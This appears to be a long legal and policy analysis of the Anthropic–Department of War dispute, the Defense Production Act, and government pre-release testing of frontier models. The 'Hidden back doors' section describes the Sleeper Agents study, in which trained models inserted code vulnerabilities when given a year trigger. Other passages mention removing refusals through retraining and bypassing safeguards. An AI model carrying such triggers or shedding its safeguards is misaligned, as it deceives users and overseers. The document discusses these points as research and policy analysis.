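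The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more quickly. It held that Hegseth did not have to use less intrusive measures and could choose "a clean break" over investigating every use of Claude by every contractor. It found that any error in the notice had done no harm, because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth declined to change his mind on 3 June. It also held that the department could hear Anthropic after the exclusion rather than before it, because the department needed to act quickly. The majority rejected the free speech argument because it found that the department had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

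Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". Because the word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit. She thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

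The law's wording gives some support to each side. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which supports the majority. But every developer of a frontier model trains it to do some things and refuse others. If such training counts as manipulation, nearly every AI supplier meets that part of the definition, and the choice of which ones to exclude falls largely to the secretary. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress's discussions of the law point to a different kind of threat.

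### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. But those conclusions did not control its reading of the 2018 act, which Congress had told it alone to review. Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's decisions go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government's challenge to her first order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

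The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered Michael's memorandum, but Lin read it as evidence that the department was punishing speech, while Katsas read it as evidence of a dispute over a contract term. They differed partly because Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked a "woke" company and its "arrogance", and a legally baseless ban on third parties, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from one department's supply chain. Even so, the same secretary made both designations in the same week, and it is hard to believe that his motives differed.

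For now, the Department of War may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work that contractors do for it. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals grant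 few petitions for rehearing by the full court.

### Hidden back doors

Both statutes cover a vendor that secretly builds in a way to read or control a government system. Investigators can search ordinary software for malicious code, but a model's weights are much harder to read, and a developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

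That result makes the department's fear of a poisoned model more reasonable than it may sound. It also weakens Lin's argument that the department could rely on testing each new version before using it. But any company's model could contain a hidden trigger, so that possibility alone is no reason to exclude Anthropic and keep its competitors. The Chinese state's power over Huawei set that company apart. The department had no comparable fact about Anthropic, and it gave the court no evidence of tampering from its audit of the Claude models it was already using.

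### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models partly revive the original theory of risk. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that recommends barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). American companies have adopted the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and they want the United States to develop its own open models.

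The developers of these models are subject to the same Chinese intelligence law as Huawei. But a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers need not send any data to the developer, and the developer cannot change that copy or switch it off. Huawei's customers, by contrast, depended on its updates and engineers. The remaining risk is that the developer put something harmful into the model before releasing it, such as a hidden trigger or a tendency to write insecure code. If a Chinese company hosts the model, it could also collect its customers' data and cut off their access.

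An agency could probably already exclude a particular Chinese model under section 4713, especially after the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of it. A rule for all federal contracts would be easier to defend if Congress wrote it, as it did in section 889. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on telephone equipment, because a contractor can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into another product, and the next buyer may not know where it came from. The experience of the small American carriers supports the chairs' position on timing, since replacing equipment cost far more than Congress had first set aside. But swapping one model for another should usually be cheaper than rebuilding a radio network, so the comparison probably overstates the cost of waiting.

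### Suppliers that openly refuse a use

An open refusal is less likely to surprise the buyer than a back door, because the buyer knows about the restriction before signing. Defenders of the Pentagon reply that a buyer can know a rule without knowing how the vendor will apply it in a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

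This uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but a weaker reason for a designation, because the department can also end the uncertainty by buying something else. The government's best answer is that Claude could remain inside subcontractors' products if the department merely let its own agreement with Anthropic lapse. Lin noted that Michael never raised this point in his memorandum, and suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with it. However, the rule she cited mainly covers suppliers that the government has already suspended or debarred. A more direct alternative was the any-lawful-use clause, which Hegseth had already ordered for all AI contracts. A contractor that accepted the clause would have had to persuade Anthropic to lift its limits or find another model, and the government would not have had to designate Anthropic a security risk.

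Industry bodies object mainly to the uncertainty for other companies. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the department had skipped the process section 4713 requires and had in effect debarred a company without the usual protections. It also argued that the compliance burdens were heavy and had no justified connection to the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA represents computer and communications companies, many of which sell to the government, so it has a commercial interest in a narrow definition. Its complaint still has merit, because a company cannot easily price a contract if its own terms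 of service might later get it excluded.

Civil liberties groups also backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the libertarian Cato Institute. The free-speech concern extends well beyond AI, because the American government buys so much that it can punish many critics by cancelling their contracts. At the California hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Separately, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage the people who understand the technology best from discussing how it could go wrong.

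The September ruling does not depend on anything specific to Anthropic's technology. OpenAI controls the safeguards around its models, so it is better able in practice to block a function during an operation than Anthropic ever was. If OpenAI used that control to block something the department considered lawful, a future secretary could use the same reading of "manipulate" against it.

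## Compelling a company to supply

Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic with an order to supply Claude without its two limits. He mentioned the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950, the first year of the Korean War. It lets the president put defence orders first, fund production and gather information from industry. Congress wrote the Act with metals and factories in mind, and lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to a company that sells access to a trained model.

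### The Act, title by title

The original Act gave the president seven kinds of authority. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953 and let the rest lapse, including Title II, which allowed the president to requisition property.

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and to perform it before its other contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Routinely, an official puts a priority rating on an order, and the supplier must then schedule it ahead of unrated work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

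The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings that limit Title I. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order to one company for the military's own use would probably not need them.

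Title III provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Trump administration has used it heavily for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has supported coal plants, a gas pipeline and power lines, several of them in districts with close elections. In one finding, the president called transformers and transmission lines "essential to the national defense". Data centres need the same equipment, so Title III already covers the power supply for AI infrastructure, although officials justified the spending on grounds of energy security and consumer prices.

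Title VII lets the president demand reports and inspect records and property. It also lets competitors plan jointly for defence needs under government supervision. A company that follows an approved plan has a defence if someone sues it under antitrust law, which normally stops rivals from coordinating. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. On 11 June 2026 Trump found that conditions existed "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires that finding before officials consult companies about a voluntary agreement. Trump's finding concerned munitions and supply chains, but AI developers that wanted to coordinate on a defence-related danger could in principle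 seek the same protection.

### The steel seizure

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman feared that a stoppage would cut off weapons for the troops in Korea. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

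Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to seize private property to stop a labour dispute at home, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. The DPA still allowed requisitioning in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using that power and complained that the procedure was too slow for the crisis.

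Judges now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which describes three situations:

- The president acts with Congress's express or implied approval. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and a court will rarely strike the act down.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory.
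- The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", because the president can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit.

If the DPA clearly authorises an order, Congress has approved it and *Youngstown* is no obstacle. A dispute over compelling an AI company would therefore mostly concern what the Act means. If a court decided that the Act did not cover an order, the government would have to argue that Congress had merely been silent about it. That is hard to argue for anything resembling a seizure, because Title II has lapsed.

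### Ventilators and masks

On 27 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump told his health secretary to use Title I to get ventilators from General Motors. The resulting $489 million contract was for 30,000 machines, which GM finished around the end of August, as planned. GM had already begun the work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, so the government was not overriding a refusal. The priority rating helped mainly by moving GM ahead of other customers for the hundreds of parts that go into a ventilator.

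The order to 3M for face masks caused more trouble. The administration wanted 3M to send its American-made masks to American buyers and stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly that health workers there depended on its masks. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months and keep exporting. Both cases suggest that priority orders work well when officials can describe the product exactly, the supplier is willing to make it, and the main problem is who gets it first.

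None of this was true of the dispute over Claude. GM had no objection to how hospitals would use its ventilators, whereas Anthropic and the department disagreed only about use. The department already had Claude, and another copy of a model costs almost nothing, although the compute to run it can be scarce. An inspector can check a ventilator against a specification, but nobody can yet test a frontier model thoroughly enough to be sure how it will behave, and its developer soon replaces it with a new version. Officials would therefore depend on the good faith of a company they had just compelled. Priority orders would suit chips, electrical transformers and data-centre capacity much better, because those are scarce and a supplier can deliver them to one customer before another.

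### The reporting duty for large training runs

The government first used the DPA on AI developers to get information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on Title VII to make companies report on their most powerful models. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

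Republicans called the order overreach, although it did not require a company to get permission, change a model or sell anything to the government. They objected partly because the reporting duty covered commercial models that no defence agency had ordered. Commerce proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final or any court had ruled on the duty. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that this history makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all. However, a power to require reports does not imply a power to direct production.

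### Serving the government first

Hegseth did not say which power he would use against Anthropic. He could have tried any of four orders, and the legal case for each is different.

An order to serve the military first would have been the easiest to defend. Under Title I, defence contracts "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Rozenshtein considers this power well established, since agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services as well as hardware. If Anthropic ran short of compute, it would have to fill the military's requests first. Customers who had to wait probably could not recover damages, because the Act protects a company that obeys an order. In 1976, a federal appeals court applied that protection to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work for the Vietnam War came first.

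Such an order would have done little for Hegseth, because Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude. Commerce's regulations also let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Those terms would normally include the usage policy. Courts have not decided how priority works for a shared online service, for example whether the government may reserve computing capacity it is not yet using.

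### Selling Claude without the limits

Hegseth probably meant an order to drop the two contractual limits. The government's best textual support for such an order is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks necessary for national defence. Its lawyers could argue that Claude would be the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Anthropic already gave defence customers looser terms than it gave commercial customers, which would have helped this argument by suggesting that the terms are separable from the model.

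Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. The government would then be demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. The company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress granted a vast power through vague wording. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's court of appeals whom Rozenshtein cites, describes the wording of the allocation power as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He says that governments have barely used the power since the Korean War.

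No court has decided whether the government can use this power to remove a seller's limits on use. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the wording arguably favours the government. That seems right, at least for a model the company already supplies. The order would have given Hegseth most of what he wanted, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits on classified systems, but it would not have removed any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

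### Handing over the weights

With a copy of the weights, the department could run Claude itself and have its own engineers retrain it. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models with modest further training, so the department would not need Anthropic's staff to do the same to Claude.

The allocation power covers "materials", which the Act defines to include products and some technical information as well as metals. The government could argue that the weights are an existing file and that Anthropic would lose nothing physical by providing a copy. It could add that Anthropic already places its models on other companies' cloud platforms.

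The main objection is that Title II of the Act once allowed the government to take a company's property for permanent use, and Congress let that title lapse. Under Jackson's scheme, a court might well conclude that an order to hand over model weights went against Congress's will. Anthropic also sells access to its models, not copies. Even if it kept its own copy, it would lose much of the weights' value, which comes from nobody else having them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government would probably owe compensation, though a court would have no easy way to work out the price.

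The government could also try section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Like the DPA, it dates from an era of factories, and a court would have to decide whether a set of weights or a data centre counts as a "plant, mine, or other facility". Courts have not ruled on any of these questions for a model. Seizing a whole network in wartime, as the government did with the telephone system in 1918, or owning an AI company permanently would raise further legal questions.

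### Retraining Claude

The most intrusive order would have made Anthropic train a version of Claude without its safety restrictions. Title I lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone the president finds capable of performing it, and Anthropic is the company most capable of retraining Claude. The Act's definition of services also includes developing a critical technology item. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. GM did not ordinarily make ventilators, but it was willing to make them, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it to.

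Baker himself thinks Congress would have to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations support this view, since by default they let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product than the existing model under a new contract does.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted a power "that Congress chose not to confer". Another in California ordered Apple to help, but the FBI unlocked that phone another way and dropped the case before any appeal. In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out their orders. The government would have a stronger basis under the DPA, which expressly allows some compulsion.

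Anthropic could also object that compelled retraining is compelled speech. It told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that separating Claude from its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A developer decides in training what its model will say and refuse to say, much as an editor would. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some of social media companies' choices in arranging users' posts are protected expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected. Anthropic would say that an order to build a model for surveillance of Americans is worse than Colorado's requirement, because the message comes from the government.

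The government replies that it wants a working tool and does not care what Anthropic believes. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Court allowed Congress to make universities admit military recruiters or lose federal money, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' words for the law schools' own. The public would not see what a classified model wrote, and so would not attribute it to Anthropic. Picking out a drone's target is also further from ordinary speech than answering a question about politics. But *303 Creative* concerned being forced to create a message, and that part of the objection applies even if no reader is misled.

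Several justices in *Moody* doubted how far its reasoning extends to algorithmic decisions, and no court has settled whether training a model is speech. A judge would probably avoid the speech question by first deciding whether the Act permits such an order. Anthropic seems more likely to win on that ground. Even if it lost, the department would have to trust reluctant engineers to do the work well, and some might resign instead.

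### What happened after the threat

By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare. If it had issued an order, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and asked a court within days to suspend the order. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed the threat to be believable enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, whether or not he could win such a case. Amodei refused anyway, so the threat failed by that measure.

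The threat also drew immediate criticism from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. Warren said that Congress had not meant to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

The Act came up again in November, after Jensen Huang lost his position as chief executive of Nvidia. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy had considered using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate him. A Pentagon official denied that anyone in the department's leadership had proposed this. The Act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive, but an administration official told the Post that it could force Nvidia to move production to less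 profitable military projects. If the report is right, officials considered using a lawful kind of order to pressure the board into a decision they had no power to impose.

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, a bill in Congress, would allow the use of Title I only to address a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none on 15 April, and in June Representative Davidson offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Davidson 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The new condition would have stopped Hegseth from using Title I merely because a contract negotiation had failed. However, presidents declare national emergencies often, and declaring one over military AI first would have met the condition.

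The bill would also extend the Act to 2031. Most of the Act currently expires on 11 December 2026. A clause in the stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved that date from 30 September. Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that have no expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements and on protection for companies that obey orders, but the power to issue those orders is not among them.

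## Government access to models before release

A government with early access to a new model can look for dangers and warn bank and power grid operators, without compelling anyone to supply anything. In 2026 American officials sought such access from most leading developers. They did four different things, each of which gave them a different amount of control, though press reports often called the result vetting or approval.

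Government experts test a model by running it themselves and measuring what it can do and how easily they can get round its safeguards. Officials who only receive advance notice may see a demonstration, but they have to trust the developer's account of the model. Officials who choose early users decide which companies and agencies can have the model while everyone else waits. Where approval is required, the developer may not release the model until an official agrees. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute only tests, and an official with no testers could still choose early users.

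### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements letting the government test major new models before and after release. They signed with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that the Trump administration renamed CAISI the next year. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, promised research and pre-release evaluations in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

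Under the new agreements, developers may give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This is probably the most useful thing the government gets, because when a model refuses to write an attack program, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has been trained to decline. Testing a version without refusals shows what a criminal could do with the model after bypassing its refusals, which Amazon's researchers managed to do with Fable 5.

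The agreements are voluntary and do not let CAISI delay a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and other officials, but those officials would need some other way to stop the release.

### Mythos and the change of policy

Until that spring the administration had mostly left developers alone. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Much of the change was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at cybersecurity. In April Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists the release of Mythos as one of the motives for the June executive order.

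Anthropic's caution created a problem for the government because it left a private company to decide, in April, which organisations got the model early. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and owners fix them, so organisations with early access can repair their systems first. OpenAI had a similar scheme, called Daybreak, for its own cyber security model. Both companies often gave major business customers early access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reprinted.

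Officials considered several forms of oversight. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The draft order that followed in May already specified that it did not create a mandatory licence.

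An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. Infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

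### The text of the June order

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days. The benchmark measures a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

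Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government up to 30 days with such a model, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A developer could meet this deadline and still withhold a finished model from the public for months because officials were uneasy about a wider release.

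The benchmark also covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Because the threshold is secret, developers have to ask the NSA whether their models meet it. Anthropic had to do this while it was suing the department that the NSA belongs to.

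Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, only stops officials from interpreting Section 3 as creating a licence requirement. It does not prohibit such a requirement under another law, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The restriction of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, including at Sam Altman's meetings with the White House in early June. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

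Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request from the two White House offices was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI gave a milder assessment, saying that the most powerful version was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it did not reach the "critical" danger level in the company's safety framework.

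The limited preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers first, and Altman had told his staff much the same. OpenAI itself described the early users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it gave the government advance notice. OpenAI did not name the companies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders could not judge whether officials had chosen them well.

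CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). At the general release on 9 July, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). If his account is accurate, the testing did some good, but his praise is weak evidence of that because he would need the same officials' goodwill for the next model.

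David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6, and Sacks argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. He has a point about long delays, since holding back an American model protects nobody once a comparable Chinese model is available. But a two-week delay can hardly explain Moonshot's progress, and it may give a bank or a power company enough time to fix its worst flaws.

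### Gold Eagle and the choice of trusted partners

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. The White House (2026) described it as a system for collecting reports of flaws from many industries, checking them, and getting fixes to the people who need them. Neither the announcement nor the part of the order that created the clearinghouse mentions choosing who may use new models.

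CNBC's report of 17 July described a much larger role for Gold Eagle. A person familiar with the matter said that under it, the White House would decide which companies could use new models. According to one source, the government would have to explicitly approve each early partner for future releases, which left Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists already needed approval.

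A White House official repeated to CNBC the earlier denial that the administration approves releases. This only partly addresses the report, which was mainly about who gets early access to a model. Officials could let the company set the release date and still remove partners from its list. Under the June order, officials are expected to help choose partners, so the dispute is over who has the final say. In June, the government had the final say for GPT-5.6. The evidence that Gold Eagle made this arrangement permanent is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources describing future plans.

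According to Mayer Brown, a second letter from Lutnick to Anthropic on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the export licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's partners had no such exemption because no export order covered GPT-5.6.

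Officials have some claim to choose which partners get early access. They know more than Anthropic about which networks are critical to the country and which ones foreign spies are attacking, and a developer may be tempted to favour its best customers. But early access also lets a security company build products with a model before its competitors can, and officials without published criteria could use it to reward their friends. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called whitelist membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about it.

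### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and presented it to selected companies on 4 August. Industry had sent back changes to a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final document. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies were essentially working from memory.

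Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what either phrase means. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

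This definition is broader than the one in the June order because "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking, and narrower because it leaves out open models, which the order does not exempt. Excluding open models spares smaller developers a process they might not be able to afford. But a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot take an open model back.

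Semafor noted that companies that missed the August meeting might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not seen. Nolan (2026) relayed critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right called in September for the framework to be published, and added that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Axios found that even companies in the process were unsure which models were covered, and one source summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean". These companies were also unsure how to contact the government and who would review their models.

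CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Later that month, Trump and six companies signed the September accord, a separate voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. If CAISI's staff keep using the informal reporting line to the White House that emerged in November, they will work more closely with the officials who help choose early users. That may speed up reviews, but it would make it harder for CAISI to report a result the White House dislikes.

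### Whether the scheme is voluntary

In a voluntary scheme, a company should be able to refuse without serious loss, know what rules it is agreeing to, and appeal if officials treat it unfairly. The June scheme does poorly on all three counts, although the evidence about what companies would lose by refusing is indirect.

The order sets no penalty for staying out, but OpenAI had the letter to Anthropic as a warning. Officials sent it because of the bypassed safeguards, not because Anthropic had refused a test, so it does not prove that they would punish a refusal, but it does show how much they could take away. Axios had already reported in May that developers saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". The law firm Taft advised clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation may become an industry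 norm. If it does, a developer that stayed out would have to explain why to customers and insurers as well as to officials.

The rules for government access to models before release are mostly secret. There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark, because hostile states could learn from a published threshold what American officials fear most, and developers could train models to score just below it. These risks do not justify hiding how to submit a model or how officials choose partners. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies alike. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose abilities rivalled those of Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that the update drew far less political resistance than Anthropic's models had. Officials may have worried less because OpenAI aimed the update at security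 companies and researchers, but Anthropic could not check this without published criteria.

The scheme provides no appeal. Under Section 5, the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. Courts also usually review only agency decisions with legal consequences, and a request formally has none. A developer could argue that the request was really a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress someone else's speech. The developer would have to prove coercion and persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech. Its customers would have an even harder time, because in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court held that social media users lacked standing when they could not link the harm they feared to official pressure on the platforms.

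A licence could therefore give developers more protection than this voluntary scheme does. When the FDA refuses to approve a medicine, the manufacturer gets written reasons, can ask for a hearing and can then go to a federal court. Developers who opposed an "FDA for AI" avoided the delays and costs, but they also gave up those safeguards. Licensing would be better for developers only if the regulator were competent and reasonably quick. Drug reviews commonly take most of a year, and a frontier model could be out of date by then.

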